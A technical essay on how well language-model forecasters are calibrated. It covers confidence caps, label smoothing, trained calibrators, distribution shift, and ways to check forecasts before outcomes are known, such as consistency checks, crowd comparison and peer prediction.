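A confidence cap can help only a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme. The best evidence here that language models have this problem is in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026). They asked several models to write down probabilities for 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Reliability diagrams showed that the models were overconfident, in agreement with three earlier studies that the paper cites. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, which all have successors, so the finding may not hold for today's best systems.

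Calibration depended heavily on how Dai and colleagues obtained the probability from the model. Llama 3.3's written forecasts had an ECE of 0.119, but ECE rose to 0.265 when they used the probability of the token "Yes" compared with "No". The model had already written out its reasons by the time it reached the answer, and it gave nearly all the probability to one token. Label smoothing during fine-tuning acts on token probabilities of this kind. It does not directly change the figure in a written forecast, because it treats "90" as a token to predict rather than a claim about how often something happens.

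The opposite error is hedging, or staying too close to 50%. Levy's models that answered 50% to every question are an extreme case, and a cap could not have improved them. A milder form appears when someone averages forecasts. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the forecasts is still 70%. Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means moving the average away from 50%. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 would move it from 70% to 84%. If label smoothing with α = 0.1 had first reduced both forecasts to 68%, the average would be even further from 84%.

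Averaging several answers from one model calls for less extremising, since they all draw on the same evidence. Turtel and colleagues found that taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score but raised ECE for all five rewards. The increases in ECE are consistent with slight hedging, but they are tiny, and measured ECE is also noisier with one forecast per question instead of five.

### A separate calibrator

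Dai and colleagues keep the forecasting model unchanged and train a second, much smaller model to correct its forecasts. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, based on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, takes the question and the first model's forecast and produces a probability distribution over the event's possible probabilities. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

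The distribution is a mixture of five beta distributions, each with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Outcomes alone cannot determine the width. For example, a beta distribution with a = 30 and b = 20 and one with a = 3 and b = 2 both have a mean of 60% and the same log loss on any outcome, but the first has a standard deviation of about 7 points and the second 20 points. The calibrator therefore also learns from human forecasts, by matching its distribution to the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus or to price movements on Polymarket.

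Dai and colleagues require a and b to be greater than 1 to prevent overly extreme predictions. This regulariser limits confidence by excluding distributions that peak at 0% or 100%, but it does not cap the mean. The calibrator can still output 99% if a is large enough, which means just over 99 when b is close to 1.

They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and compared it with ordinary recalibration fitted on 1,917 later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the forecaster, the results on the test questions were:

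| Method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling accounts for most of the improvement. The calibrator adds a little more because it takes the question as input and can change the order of the forecasts, which Platt scaling cannot do. The human crowd has a worse ECE than the calibrator, but its Brier score is less than half the calibrator's because it is far better at separating events that happen from those that do not. Part of this lead may come from timing, since the Polymarket data include prices up to the close of each market.

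The calibrator's advantage was larger on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that had supplied none of the training data. With Qwen3-32B as the forecaster, the results were:

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Written forecast | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Model from *Future-as-Label* | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.228 | 0.059 |

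Platt scaling, isotonic regression and outcome-based training all helped on Metaculus and Polymarket questions but made forecasts worse on Kalshi. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on outcomes, which reduced its ECE on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions from 0.111 to 0.046. On Kalshi, the trained model was less well calibrated than the original, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

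## Whether calibration carries over to questions without known outcomes

Researchers needed the outcomes of the Kalshi questions to see that recalibration and outcome-based training had failed on them. People mostly want forecasts for questions that are still open, which can't be checked this way.

Some open questions closely resemble resolved ones. For example, a model tested on last month's questions about weekly fuel prices may face the same questions next week. Other open questions have a deadline in ten years instead of ten days, concern a rarer event, or cover a subject missing from the test set.

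Some questions will never have an outcome. Nobody will observe whether a war would have started if the other candidate had won an election. The question "If the central bank raises rates in June, will unemployment exceed 6% by December?" has no answer if the bank leaves rates alone. The question "Will AI transform society by 2030?" has no answer until someone defines "transform".

### Two worlds with the same record

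Two worlds could have the same resolved questions, with the same text and outcomes, but differ in how their open questions turn out. If a developer in each world trained a model on the resolved questions with the same code and random seed, the two models would be identical and give the same forecasts on the open questions. If 80% of the open events given an 80% probability then happened in the first world, but only 30% did in the second, the model would be calibrated in the first world and badly overconfident in the second.

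This argument applies whatever the training method. Strictly proper losses, label smoothing, focal loss and temperature scaling all use data from resolved questions, which are the same in both worlds. No training loss can therefore guarantee calibration on the open questions without an assumption that rules out the second world. That assumption may be very reasonable, but it has to be justified by knowledge about the questions, which the loss function doesn't contain.

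Partial knowledge gives a partial guarantee. Suppose that 80% of the resolved events given 80% happened, and that a share s of the open questions given 80% behaves the same way. If we know nothing about the rest, the frequency F among all these open questions satisfies

0.8s ≤ F ≤ 0.8s + (1 − s)

F is lowest if none of the unfamiliar events happen and highest if all of them do. With s = 0.7, F lies between 0.56 and 0.86, so the forecast of 80% could be up to 24 points too high or up to 6 points too low.

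More resolved questions cannot make this interval narrower than 1 − s. With a million of them, it would still run from 0.56 to 0.86. With only 200, chance error in the measured 80% widens it to roughly 0.52 to 0.90. Even a modest assumption about the unfamiliar events narrows the interval more than extra data would. If between 50% and 90% of those events will happen, F lies between 0.71 and 0.83.

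### Assumptions that would close the gap

The simplest assumption that lets calibration carry over to open questions is exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the resolved and open questions would be equally probable. Which questions have resolved is then a matter of chance. If the questions are also independent, and a model gives 80% to 200 resolved events and 50 open ones, the fraction that happens in one group will usually be within 13 percentage points of the fraction in the other.

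Covariate shift is a weaker assumption that lets the mix of questions change but keeps the chance of "yes" the same for any given question and evidence. Suppose a model gives 80% both to political events that happen 90% of the time and to economic events that happen 70% of the time. It is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each. If nine-tenths of the open questions are about economics, the events happen only 72% of the time. A developer who knows the new mix can predict this by giving each economic question in the test set a weight of 1.8 and each political one a weight of 0.2.

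Reweighting requires overlap: every kind of open question must also occur among the resolved ones. The estimate is noisy when a kind that is common among the open questions is rare among the resolved ones. If 5% of the resolved questions but half of the open ones have a deadline more than a year away, each resolved long-range question needs a weight of 10. A thousand resolved questions then provide about as much information as 190 unweighted ones.

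A model that was calibrated within every topic would stay calibrated when the mix of topics changed. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tests corrections based on features of a language model's written reasoning. The corrections were fitted without any information about topics, but on all four datasets they reduced both the average and the worst calibration error within topics, compared with calibrating all the answers together. Some errors therefore seem to depend on the kind of reasoning as well as the topic. The corrections would carry over to a new topic only if the same reasoning features went with the same errors there.

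Calibration is harder to carry over to a single question. Horowitz and Gal prove a bound on how much calibration error can differ between two similar cases. Suppose a model's forecast on a resolved question is two percentage points from the true probability, and its forecast on a similar open question is one point higher. Its error on the open question is then at most three points plus the difference between the two events' true probabilities, which nobody can measure while the second question is open.

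### Where forecasting breaks the assumptions

A long record can give almost no evidence about a forecaster's calibration when the events share a common cause. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of events that all have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Before anyone knows which, 50% is the right forecast for each event. But once 1,000 have resolved, the observed frequency will be close to 25% or 75%, and the forecasts will look badly miscalibrated.

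Suppose the observed frequency was 75%, and a developer changes every 50% forecast to 75%. If next year's events share a newly drawn probability, this recalibration raises the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.3125. Real events are usually less closely linked. For example, national issues affect every local election in America, while a state ballot measure affects only races in that state. If events come in blocks of 50 that always share an outcome, 1,000 questions amount to only 20 observations.

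Short horizons are a second problem, because nobody can train or test on a question before it resolves. Adding long-range questions that happened to resolve early can make the problem worse. For example, if 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the right forecast is about 40%. After one year, about 50 questions have resolved, all "yes", so recalibrating on them would turn 40% into 100%.

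Paleka and colleagues found that a published dataset covering resolutions up to January 2024 included questions with later deadlines that had resolved early. For example, the question of whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036 could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of the dataset. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which a tester could verify every possible answer by the test date. This removes the bias, but also most of the long-range questions. Training on questions in date order doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then learns to forecast only a short time ahead.

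The questions are also spread unevenly across subjects. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting models, in which 3,220 of the 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflict and follow two templates. Good calibration on this benchmark could therefore depend heavily on one narrow type of question.

Researchers also tend to drop ambiguous questions, which may differ from the rest. In the live-training experiment, researchers left out the roughly 36% of questions that did not resolve promptly. If the same share of open questions behaves in an unknown way, s is 0.64, and a measured frequency of 80% means only that the true frequency is between 51% and 87%.

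### Questions that never resolve

A conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 such questions, the condition comes true for 20 of them, and 16 of those resolve yes. The outcomes of the other 80 are unknown, so the yes rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why the conditions came true. Central banks often raise rates when the economy is strong, so questions about what follows a rate rise tend to resolve in good times. If a coin toss decided whether each condition came true, the resolved questions would be a random sample of all the questions, and the frequency observed in them would carry over to the rest.

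No counterfactual about the past ever resolves, so s is zero and the range is 0% to 100% unless someone assumes that counterfactuals behave like some set of resolved questions. A vague claim has no true frequency to estimate. Someone can replace it with a precise question, but another precise version might have a different answer. Both kinds of question allow only indirect checks, such as consistency tests.

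### Regularised networks under distribution shift

Image classification provides the most direct evidence about distribution shift, because researchers can label the new photographs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, which showed that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy is partly maintained. *FedLAS* (2026) notes that temperature scaling works well on familiar data but poorly on shifted data.

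In 2021, Singh and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on two newer sets of photographs collected by the same process. For VGG-16, the expected calibration errors in percent were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.80 | 11.28 | 16.32 |
| Label smoothing | 3.86 | 6.84 | 11.26 |
| Confidence penalty | 4.32 | 10.16 | 15.60 |
| Focal loss | 3.48 | 10.51 | 14.61 |
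| Mixup | 3.75 | 6.87 | 9.77 |

On the new photographs, all the regularised networks were better calibrated than the ordinary one, but much worse calibrated than they had been on the original test set. The ECE of focal loss, for example, was three to four times as high as before. Label smoothing remained worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 77% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 86% for cross-entropy.

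In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts included new locations in wildlife photographs, different scanners and patient populations in chest X-rays, and different stains on tissue slides. Before recalibration, combining label smoothing (α = 0.05) with a confidence penalty (β = 0.1) gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. Neither method was as reliable alone. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

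Improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. For example, suppose a network assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time on familiar images but 75% of the time on shifted ones. A temperature of 2 lowers the 90% to 75%, which matches the accuracy on shifted images but is 15 points too low for familiar ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best way to recalibrate a single network was to add some photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the usual validation images. They used about one texture photograph for every ten validation images. When they averaged several networks' predictions, the texture photographs often made calibration worse, and ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging worked better. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift, regardless of the recalibration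 method.

These results support mild regularisation when a developer expects a shift and cannot recalibrate. But shifted photographs are usually harder to classify, so lowering confidence usually helps, whereas new forecasting questions may be easier. If a model gives 10% to events that happen 2% of the time, moving its forecasts towards 50% makes them worse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still lists calibration under shift as an open research direction.

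### Forecasters by horizon and topic

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models can make worse forecasts at long horizons. They asked 28 models to forecast quantities such as population and treasury in simulated games of FreeCiv, a strategy game. Each model gave five quantiles for each forecast, such as the value the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

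Most of the reversal came from the upper quantiles, which the more capable models raised to follow growth that later stopped. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before declining, but not with series that grew linearly before a similar drop. On American measles records from 1928 to 1962, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.42 at 16 weeks. Warning the models that the trend might not continue did not reduce the effect on COVID-19 or hyperinflation data. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian hyperinflation, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high.

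The problem did not appear in yes/no questions about the same simulated games, where more capable models had better Brier scores (a correlation of +0.45). A confidence cap would not fix the problem. If a model is certain that a quantity will exceed some threshold and it does not, capping its confidence at 95% lowers the Brier score at that threshold only from 1 to 0.9025, and a forecast that is far too high is wrong at many thresholds.

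*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested three time-series models on a simulated series that had already levelled off near 200. The series stayed there, but all three models forecast a decline, to between 98 and 146 after 48 steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined time-series models that forecast distant dates by feeding their own predictions back in. Those that predicted fewer steps at a time were worse calibrated over long periods, largely because they were overconfident.

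*LEAP* (2026) offers some evidence that caution helps at long horizons. Its method elicits likelihoods from a language model and combines them into a forecast. The resulting forecasts spread probability more conservatively than those made by asking for the whole forecast at once. The method's advantage grew with the horizon on all four reported measures, but it also changes how the model uses evidence, so caution may not be the main reason for the advantage.

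Training can help more at some horizons than at others. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model scored higher than GLM-5.3 on short horizons (56.4 versus 48.9) but lower on long ones (52.3 versus 57.4). The score measures forecast quality, so it does not show which model was better calibrated.

The evidence by topic is weaker. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four language models on 25 questions in each of six topics. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sports. But if a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 25 forecasts evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce a typical gap of 26 percentage points between the forecast probability and the observed frequency in each bin.

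Some of the probabilities also appear to have been wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes/no answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The scoring may have treated the model's confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

### What a cap protects against

The best argument for capping forecasts on open questions is that a cap limits the damage from a mistake. With a ceiling of 95%, a wrong "yes" forecast has a log loss of at most 3.0, compared with 6.9 for a forecast of 99.9%. A gambler who bets at even odds and wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it on an event with forecast probability q. If the event doesn't happen, a gambler who started with $1,000 has $100 left after a forecast of 95%, but only $2 after one of 99.9%.

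Lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 95% raises the log loss from 0.001 to 0.051 when the event happens. It still reduces the average log loss if more than about 1.3% of such events, or one in 79, fail to happen. A developer with enough data can check this failure rate on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, a rate above 1.3% is often plausible, so a 95% ceiling can be a sensible precaution. The ceiling matters much less under the Brier score, where it lowers the largest possible loss only from 0.998 to 0.9025.

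The two-worlds bound also provides an argument for label smoothing. If events happened with frequency a on resolved questions, the middle of the interval for open questions is

sa + (1 − s)/2

This forecast minimises the largest possible squared gap from the true frequency. It is also the population minimiser for label smoothing on a yes/no question, with p = a and α = 1 − s. When a is 80% and s is 0.7, the formula gives 71%, which can be at most 15 points from the true frequency, while the original forecast of 80% could be 24 points away.

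A developer who thinks that a tenth of the open questions could behave in any way therefore has a reason to apply this formula with α = 0.1. But someone has to choose s, and the best forecast depends on what the developer wants to limit. In the same example, a forecast of 56% minimises the largest possible expected log loss. Neither 56% nor 71% is an estimate of how often the events will happen. If the unfamiliar questions behave like the familiar ones, 71% is nine points too low.

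A limit on losses doesn't make forecasts calibrated. Someone who gives 95% to events that happen half the time never has a log loss above 3.0, but is 45 points overconfident. Someone who answers 50% to everything has a log loss of 0.69 on every question. That is the lowest worst-case loss of any forecast, but 50% is miscalibrated unless half of the events happen. A cap can also create errors on familiar questions. For example, label smoothing can keep a model's forecasts for rare events too high by setting a floor on its probabilities.

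Regularised training doesn't guarantee the limit on losses either. A network trained with label smoothing can still output more than 95% on a new question, and focal loss sets no ceiling on forecasts. A developer who wants a firm limit has to clip the forecasts after training, which is possible with any training loss.

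## Checking forecasts when no outcome is available

An evaluator who can't wait for an outcome has to compare a forecast with something else, such as the forecaster's other answers, a crowd's forecast or a rival's forecast. Some of these comparisons can expose a bad forecast immediately, but none can establish calibration, because open questions could turn out in different ways given the same record so far.

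### Consistency checks

A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election has made a mistake, whoever wins. An evaluator can look for such mistakes with a consistency check, which involves asking a set of logically related questions separately and testing whether the answers contradict each other.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into such tests. To measure how badly a set of answers breaks a rule, they treat the answers as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader bets with a market maker who pays log(p′/p) to someone who moves the price of a true statement from p to p′. If a model gives probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

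−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when a + b = 1. For answers of 50% and 60%, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and earns 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count any larger profit as a failed check. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057, because the same gap produces a larger profit when the answers are near 0% or 100%. A second measure is the number of standard deviations between the answers and those of a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs.

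They tested forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The questions came from the platforms Manifold and Metaculus and from news articles, and all had resolved after the models' training data ended. This allowed a comparison between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

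| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlations in the table use the trading measure. With the second measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check did best. The negation check was useless on the news questions, where the less consistent forecasters did slightly better.

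Some of this predictive power comes from general ability. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and all the models are now old. The Brier score also mixes calibration with refinement, so a high correlation with it doesn't show that consistent forecasters are better calibrated.

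Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with the trader's corrected prices, so that forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation would become 45% and 55%. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate on real outcomes. Training a model to pass a few checks could have even worse results, because a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

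A forecaster can also pass every check and still be badly wrong. Suppose someone believes that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time and correctly works out every other probability from that belief. They forecast an 81% chance of two heads in a row and a 19% chance of any other result. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting against these forecasts, even though the true probability of two heads is 25%.

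### Smoothed forecasts that do not add up

Label smoothing produces a recognisable inconsistency. Its population minimiser on a yes/no question is (1 − α)p + α/2. If a model answers n separate yes/no questions of which exactly one will resolve yes, the true probabilities sum to 1, so the forecasts sum to

(1 − α) + nα/2 = 1 + α(n/2 − 1)

With α = 0.1, the model's probabilities sum to 1.05 for three candidates in an election, 1.4 for ten, and 5.9 for the 100 cardinals in a papal conclave. A trader could sell a contract on each of the ten candidates at the model's prices, collect $1.40, and pay out $1 to whoever holds the winner's contract.

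This check measures an actual calibration error before the result is known. Exactly one of the ten candidates must win, so the observed frequency across the ten questions will be 10%. The forecasts average 14%, which is four percentage points too high whoever wins.

Under label smoothing, the probabilities of a statement and its negation still sum to exactly 1, so the negation check can't detect the distortion. Nor can it detect the distortions from focal loss, the confidence penalty and temperature scaling, which all treat yes and no alike. Summing the probabilities of ten candidates can reveal them. If each candidate has a 10% chance, focal loss with γ = 1 gives each one 22.6%, for a sum of 2.26 instead of 1. An overconfident model that has doubled all its logits gives each one 1.2%, for a sum of 0.12.

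Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules. Ideal smoothing satisfies six of them, including those for negation, paraphrase and logical consequence, but it generally breaks the conditional rule. Suppose A has a 10% chance, and B has a 10% chance if A happens. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raises both probabilities to 14%, which implies a 1.96% chance that both events happen. The true chance is 1%, but the smoothed model's direct forecast is 5.9%, three times the chance implied by its other two forecasts.

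Dividing every forecast by the sum makes the forecasts consistent but can take them further from the truth. If the favourite among ten candidates has a 91% chance and each of the others has 1%, smoothing gives 86.9% and 5.9%. Dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives 62.1% and 4.2%, so the favourite's forecast is 29 points too low, compared with four before the division. The inversion formula for label smoothing would restore the correct 91% and 1%. If the model followed the ideal line, an evaluator can estimate α from the sum S, as (S − 1)/(n/2 − 1), but a real network may produce the same sum for other reasons.

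Checking whether the probabilities sum to 1 can't detect errors when a model chooses among all ten candidates in one question, because softmax makes them sum to 1 whether or not they are right.

### Comparison with a crowd

ForecastBench draws half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many of these stay open for months or years. In the original design (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*), an open question's score is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. The score changes each night as the crowd forecast moves. When the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that this gives a good estimate in the meantime because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

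Scoring against an accurate crowd removes most of the noise in single outcomes, so an evaluator needs far fewer questions to tell a forecast of 70% from one of 80%. But the method assumes that the crowd is right, and it penalises a forecaster who knows more than the crowd. If the crowd gives 60% to an event with a true probability of 80%, an honest forecast of 80% scores 0.04, while a copy of the crowd forecast gets a perfect score of 0. When the forecasts are scored against the outcome instead, the honest one has the better expected Brier score, at 0.16 compared with 0.20.

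Scores for open and resolved questions also differ in scale. If an event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0 while the question is open and 0.25 once it resolves. A model with more open questions can therefore look better even if its forecasts are no more accurate.

Market prices can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the event. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses price movements to value pieces of information, lists thin trading, strategic trading and compensation for risk as reasons. It tests whether later prices equal the earlier price on average. If a contract costs 70 cents today, next month's price should also average 70 cents, or traders could profit from the drift. The prices in *CruxBench* passed this test, but a market that is always five points too high would also pass until its questions resolve. An ideally smoothed forecaster passes too, because smoothing with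 α = 0.1 makes its forecasts move 90% as much as the true probability but adds no drift.

Another problem arises when the model has seen the crowd forecast. In the ForecastBench tournament, models receive the market's forecast as part of the question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it received, and that it submitted exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. A model can also find market forecasts by searching the web or remember them from training. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn in their paper on evaluation pitfalls that claims of matching human forecasters may be circular.

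Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) instead compares 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices the forecasters were given. On resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

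Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only their 57 resolved questions. This suggests that the tournament ranking no longer counts open questions, although ForecastBench (2025) still described the crowd comparison in conference slides. Dominus also found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A model that followed the ideal line for label smoothing with α = 0.1 would make only forecasts between 5% and 95%, so it could never match those prices.

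### Scoring against other forecasters

Many questions have no market price to compare a forecast with. For such questions, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, and a closer prediction earns a better score. The hope is that the best way to predict a skilled group's forecast is to work out the right answer.

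Whether honesty pays depends on what the other group knows. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each forecaster finds an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. A forecaster whose clue points to "yes" should believe 70%. The other group has only its own clue, which also points to "yes" with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

It will answer 70% in that case and 30% otherwise, for an average of 53.2%. Under squared distance, the forecaster's best answer is 53%, so the score rewards hedging much as a confidence-capping regulariser does.

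If the other group has both clues, its answer will be 84% when the clues agree and 50% when they disagree. The average is exactly 70%, so the forecaster does best by answering honestly. In general, this holds if the others are honest and know everything the forecaster knows, even if they also know more. Sharing evidence before anyone answers helps meet this condition, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

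Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, handles private clues better. Each person reports only whether their clue pointed to "yes" or "no". The organiser uses that report to calculate the probability that another person reports "yes", then applies a proper score to this probability, with the other person's actual report as the outcome. With the clues above, a report of "yes" implies a 58% chance that the other person also reports "yes". If the other person is honest, an honest report has an expected log score of −0.680 and a false one −0.732.

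The organiser has to know how accurate the clues are, and even then honesty is not the only stable outcome. If everyone always reports "yes", each person scores log 0.58, or −0.545, which is better than the honest score. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding agreement on the same question and subtracting agreement across different questions. Honest reports then score 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 on average, and constant reports score zero. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. It needs many respondents with the same prior beliefs, but the organiser doesn't have to know those beliefs.

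None of these methods can distinguish shared knowledge from shared error. If two language models learned from the same misleading article, they will agree for the wrong reason and score well. If both follow the ideal line for label smoothing with α = 0.1, both will assign a probability of 5.09% to an event whose true probability is 0.1%, and reciprocal scoring will treat 5.09% as the right answer. Using these scores as a training reward would reinforce the error.

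### Estimating calibration error without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy or calibration from the open questions and the model's forecasts on them. Without outcomes, these methods have to assume that the open questions resemble the resolved ones in some specific way. Reweighting by topic, for example, assumes that the chance of "yes" for a given question and evidence is the same in both groups.

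A different assumption is that only the base rate has changed. Suppose half of the resolved events happened, and the model's forecasts averaged 70% for those that did and 30% for those that did not. On the open questions, its forecasts average 38%. If the two groups' forecasts keep the same averages, the share b of open events that will happen satisfies

0.7b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.38

so b is 20%, and the forecasts are 18 points too high on average. But the same forecasts are also compatible with a model that is perfectly calibrated on the open questions, if 38% of the events will happen and the evidence for them is different from before. The open questions by themselves cannot settle which is true.

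Disagreement between networks provides another estimate. Yiding Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that if a developer trains many copies of a network with different random seeds, the rate at which two copies disagree can equal their error rate on new cases. Suppose a share r of the copies answers "yes" to a certain type of question. Two random copies disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). If the event happens with probability q, a random copy is wrong with probability

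r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q

The disagreement rate and the error rate are equal when q = r, that is, when the share of copies answering "yes" is itself a calibrated forecast. With r = 0.9, two random copies disagree 18% of the time, but if 60% of the events happen, a random copy is wrong 42% of the time. The method can therefore estimate accuracy if the copies are calibrated as a group, but it cannot test whether they are.

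### The score a forecaster should expect

A forecast also implies how well the forecaster should expect to do. Someone who gives an event probability f expects a Brier score of

f(1 − f)² + (1 − f)f² = f(1 − f)

Metaculus' *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing this self-expected score with the actual one. If the true probability is q, the actual score exceeds the self-expected score on average by

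(f − q)(2f − 1)

The difference is positive for overconfident forecasts and negative for underconfident ones on the correct side of 50%. For the questions with true probabilities of 90% and 10% used earlier, the forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecasts | Self-expected Brier score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 86% and 14%, as label smoothing teaches | 0.120 | 0.092 |
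| 99% and 1% | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The self-expected score can be computed without outcomes, but on its own it only measures confidence. The forecaster who answers 99% and 1% expects the best score but gets a worse one than the forecaster who answers 90% and 10%. If a model's self-expected score is higher on open questions than on resolved ones, its forecasts are less certain on the open questions, but they may still be overconfident.

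Once some outcomes arrive, comparing the actual score with the self-expected score gives a quick test. David Spiegelhalter's 1986 version divides the difference by the standard error that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. With 100 independent questions, the forecaster who answers 99% and 1% would typically miss the self-expected score by nine standard errors, and the one who answers 86% and 14% by only 1.2. The test therefore detects strong overconfidence much sooner than the mild underconfidence that smoothing produces. As Metaculus points out, always answering 50% makes the difference zero, so the comparison cannot replace a proper score.

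### Waiting for nearby questions and reporting ranges

Paleka and colleagues describe waiting for questions to resolve as the gold standard, but it is too slow for rapid testing. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that in two ForecastBench rounds from October and November 2025, only about 100 market questions per round had resolved by 10 April 2026. Each round normally has 250.

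A user who cares about a distant event can ask about earlier events that bear on it. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 2035. It also gives a 25% chance that talks will open by March, and a 60% chance of a treaty if they do and 20% if they don't. These answers are consistent because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. In March, the user can score the forecast about the talks and check that the treaty forecast has moved to about 60% or 20%, unless other news explains the difference. Many such questions would test the model's short-range calibration. The 60% and 20% forecasts would remain untested until the treaty is signed or the deadline passes.

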